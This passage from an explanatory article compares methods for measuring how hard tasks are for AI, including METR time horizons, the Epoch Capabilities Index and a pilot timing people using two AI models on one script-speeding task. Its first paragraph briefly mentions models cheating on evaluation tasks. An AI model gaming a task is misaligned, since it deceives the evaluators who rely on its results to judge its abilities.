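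*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an early attempt at this kind of analysis, looked for factors that explain which tasks are hard for AI, but found little. It gives several possible reasons for the weak results. The analysis mostly marked each factor as present or absent, which loses detail. A model that cheats scores zero even on a task it could have done honestly. The results were also sensitive to the human times, which depend on whom METR counts as an expert.

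A larger portfolio of attributes would need more tasks than METR has. Eight yes-or-no attributes can combine in 256 ways, but the January suite has only 228 tasks from 79 families, so a formula that used all eight could easily fit noise in the data. A larger portfolio would also make it harder to tell whether a benchmark resembles real work, because most people have a rough idea of how long jobs take at their workplace, but hardly anyone knows what mix of the eight attributes those jobs have.

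The Epoch Capabilities Index uses no human measure. It estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together from the models' results, so a task counts as hard if only strong models succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian call the index a major alternative to time horizons and point out that it can combine many benchmarks, but that its scores are harder to interpret. When every model fails a task, the index also shows little more than that the task is too hard for them. Forecasters who want to predict when AI will do a month-long job need to know how hard the job is before any model can do it.

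### The same task with different AI models

METR's November pilot didn't need to measure unaided time, because everyone used AI on the same task, which was to make a script run faster. People with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the performance that people with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. METR measured active human time, which presumably excludes hours when an agent ran alone.

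This design avoids the selection problems in METR's study of open-source developers. People have less reason to refuse, and they can't hold back particular tasks, because METR chooses the task.

The pilot measures how much a better model speeds up a person on one job, not how long the job is. The speed-up could be 1.8-fold whether the participants would have needed 10 hours or 100 without AI. It also isn't the ratio of the two models' time horizons, which depend on what a model can finish without help.

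The size of the speed-up depends on the level of performance at which METR compares the groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that people with Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 after four hours of work, and to 18 after eight. People with Fable 5 reach 20 minutes after 3.5 hours and 18 after 4.4. The Fable 5 group is then 1.8 times as fast at reaching 18 minutes, but only 1.1 times as fast at reaching 20. Neither number includes any further improvement that group makes in its remaining 3.6 hours.

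Longer tasks would make the experiment expensive. People can't do the same task afresh with the next model, so every new model needs new participants. Twenty people working 40 hours each would cost between $40,000 and $120,000 at the rates METR has paid developers. If their times varied as much as those of METR's contractors, a measured speed-up of 1.8 with ten people in each group would have a confidence interval from about 0.85 to 3.8, so METR couldn't be sure that the newer model had helped. Forty people in each group would narrow the interval to between 1.2 and 2.6.

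METR could link several experiments on the same task by multiplying their speedups. For example, if the next model were 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5, it would be 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6. This would work until people had made the script about as fast as it could go. A company could also run the experiment with its own engineers and code to measure how much a new model helps people who already have context.

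Researchers can also observe insiders doing their ordinary jobs. In February, METR planned to keep observing how its open-source developers use AI, and listed data sources ranging from totals of AI-written code to detailed transcripts. People observed this way have their usual context, but they also choose their own work. An engineer with a better model may take on harder jobs, which would hide some of the model's benefit.

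### How the methods compare

| Method | Whose time or cost? | Is context included? | Does it work beyond 40 hours? | Can it be compared with older horizons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' estimates | Any kind of person the expert is asked about | If the expert knows the project | Yes, but few timings exist to check them | Yes, if they describe the same kind of person |
| Language models' estimates | The person described in the prompt | Only what the prompt supplies | Yes, with the same lack of timings | Growth rates roughly, levels poorly |
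| Tasks from finished work | The insider who did the job | Partly, through the saved files and the later brief | Yes, but reviews become long | Only after converting insider time to contractor time |
| Combined cost | Everyone involved, plus the AI | Yes, as the cost of acquiring or explaining it | Yes, if someone completes the job | Only through tasks that also have human times |
| Portfolio of attributes | Several people's time and costs | If one of the attributes measures it | Yes, if the attributes can be estimated | Yes, if human time is one of the attributes |
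| Index of AI results | Nobody's | Only if the tasks require it | If some models succeed | Only through models or tasks that appear in both |
| Fixed task with different AI models | Participants' active time with AI | Only if the participants are insiders | Yes, at high cost | No |
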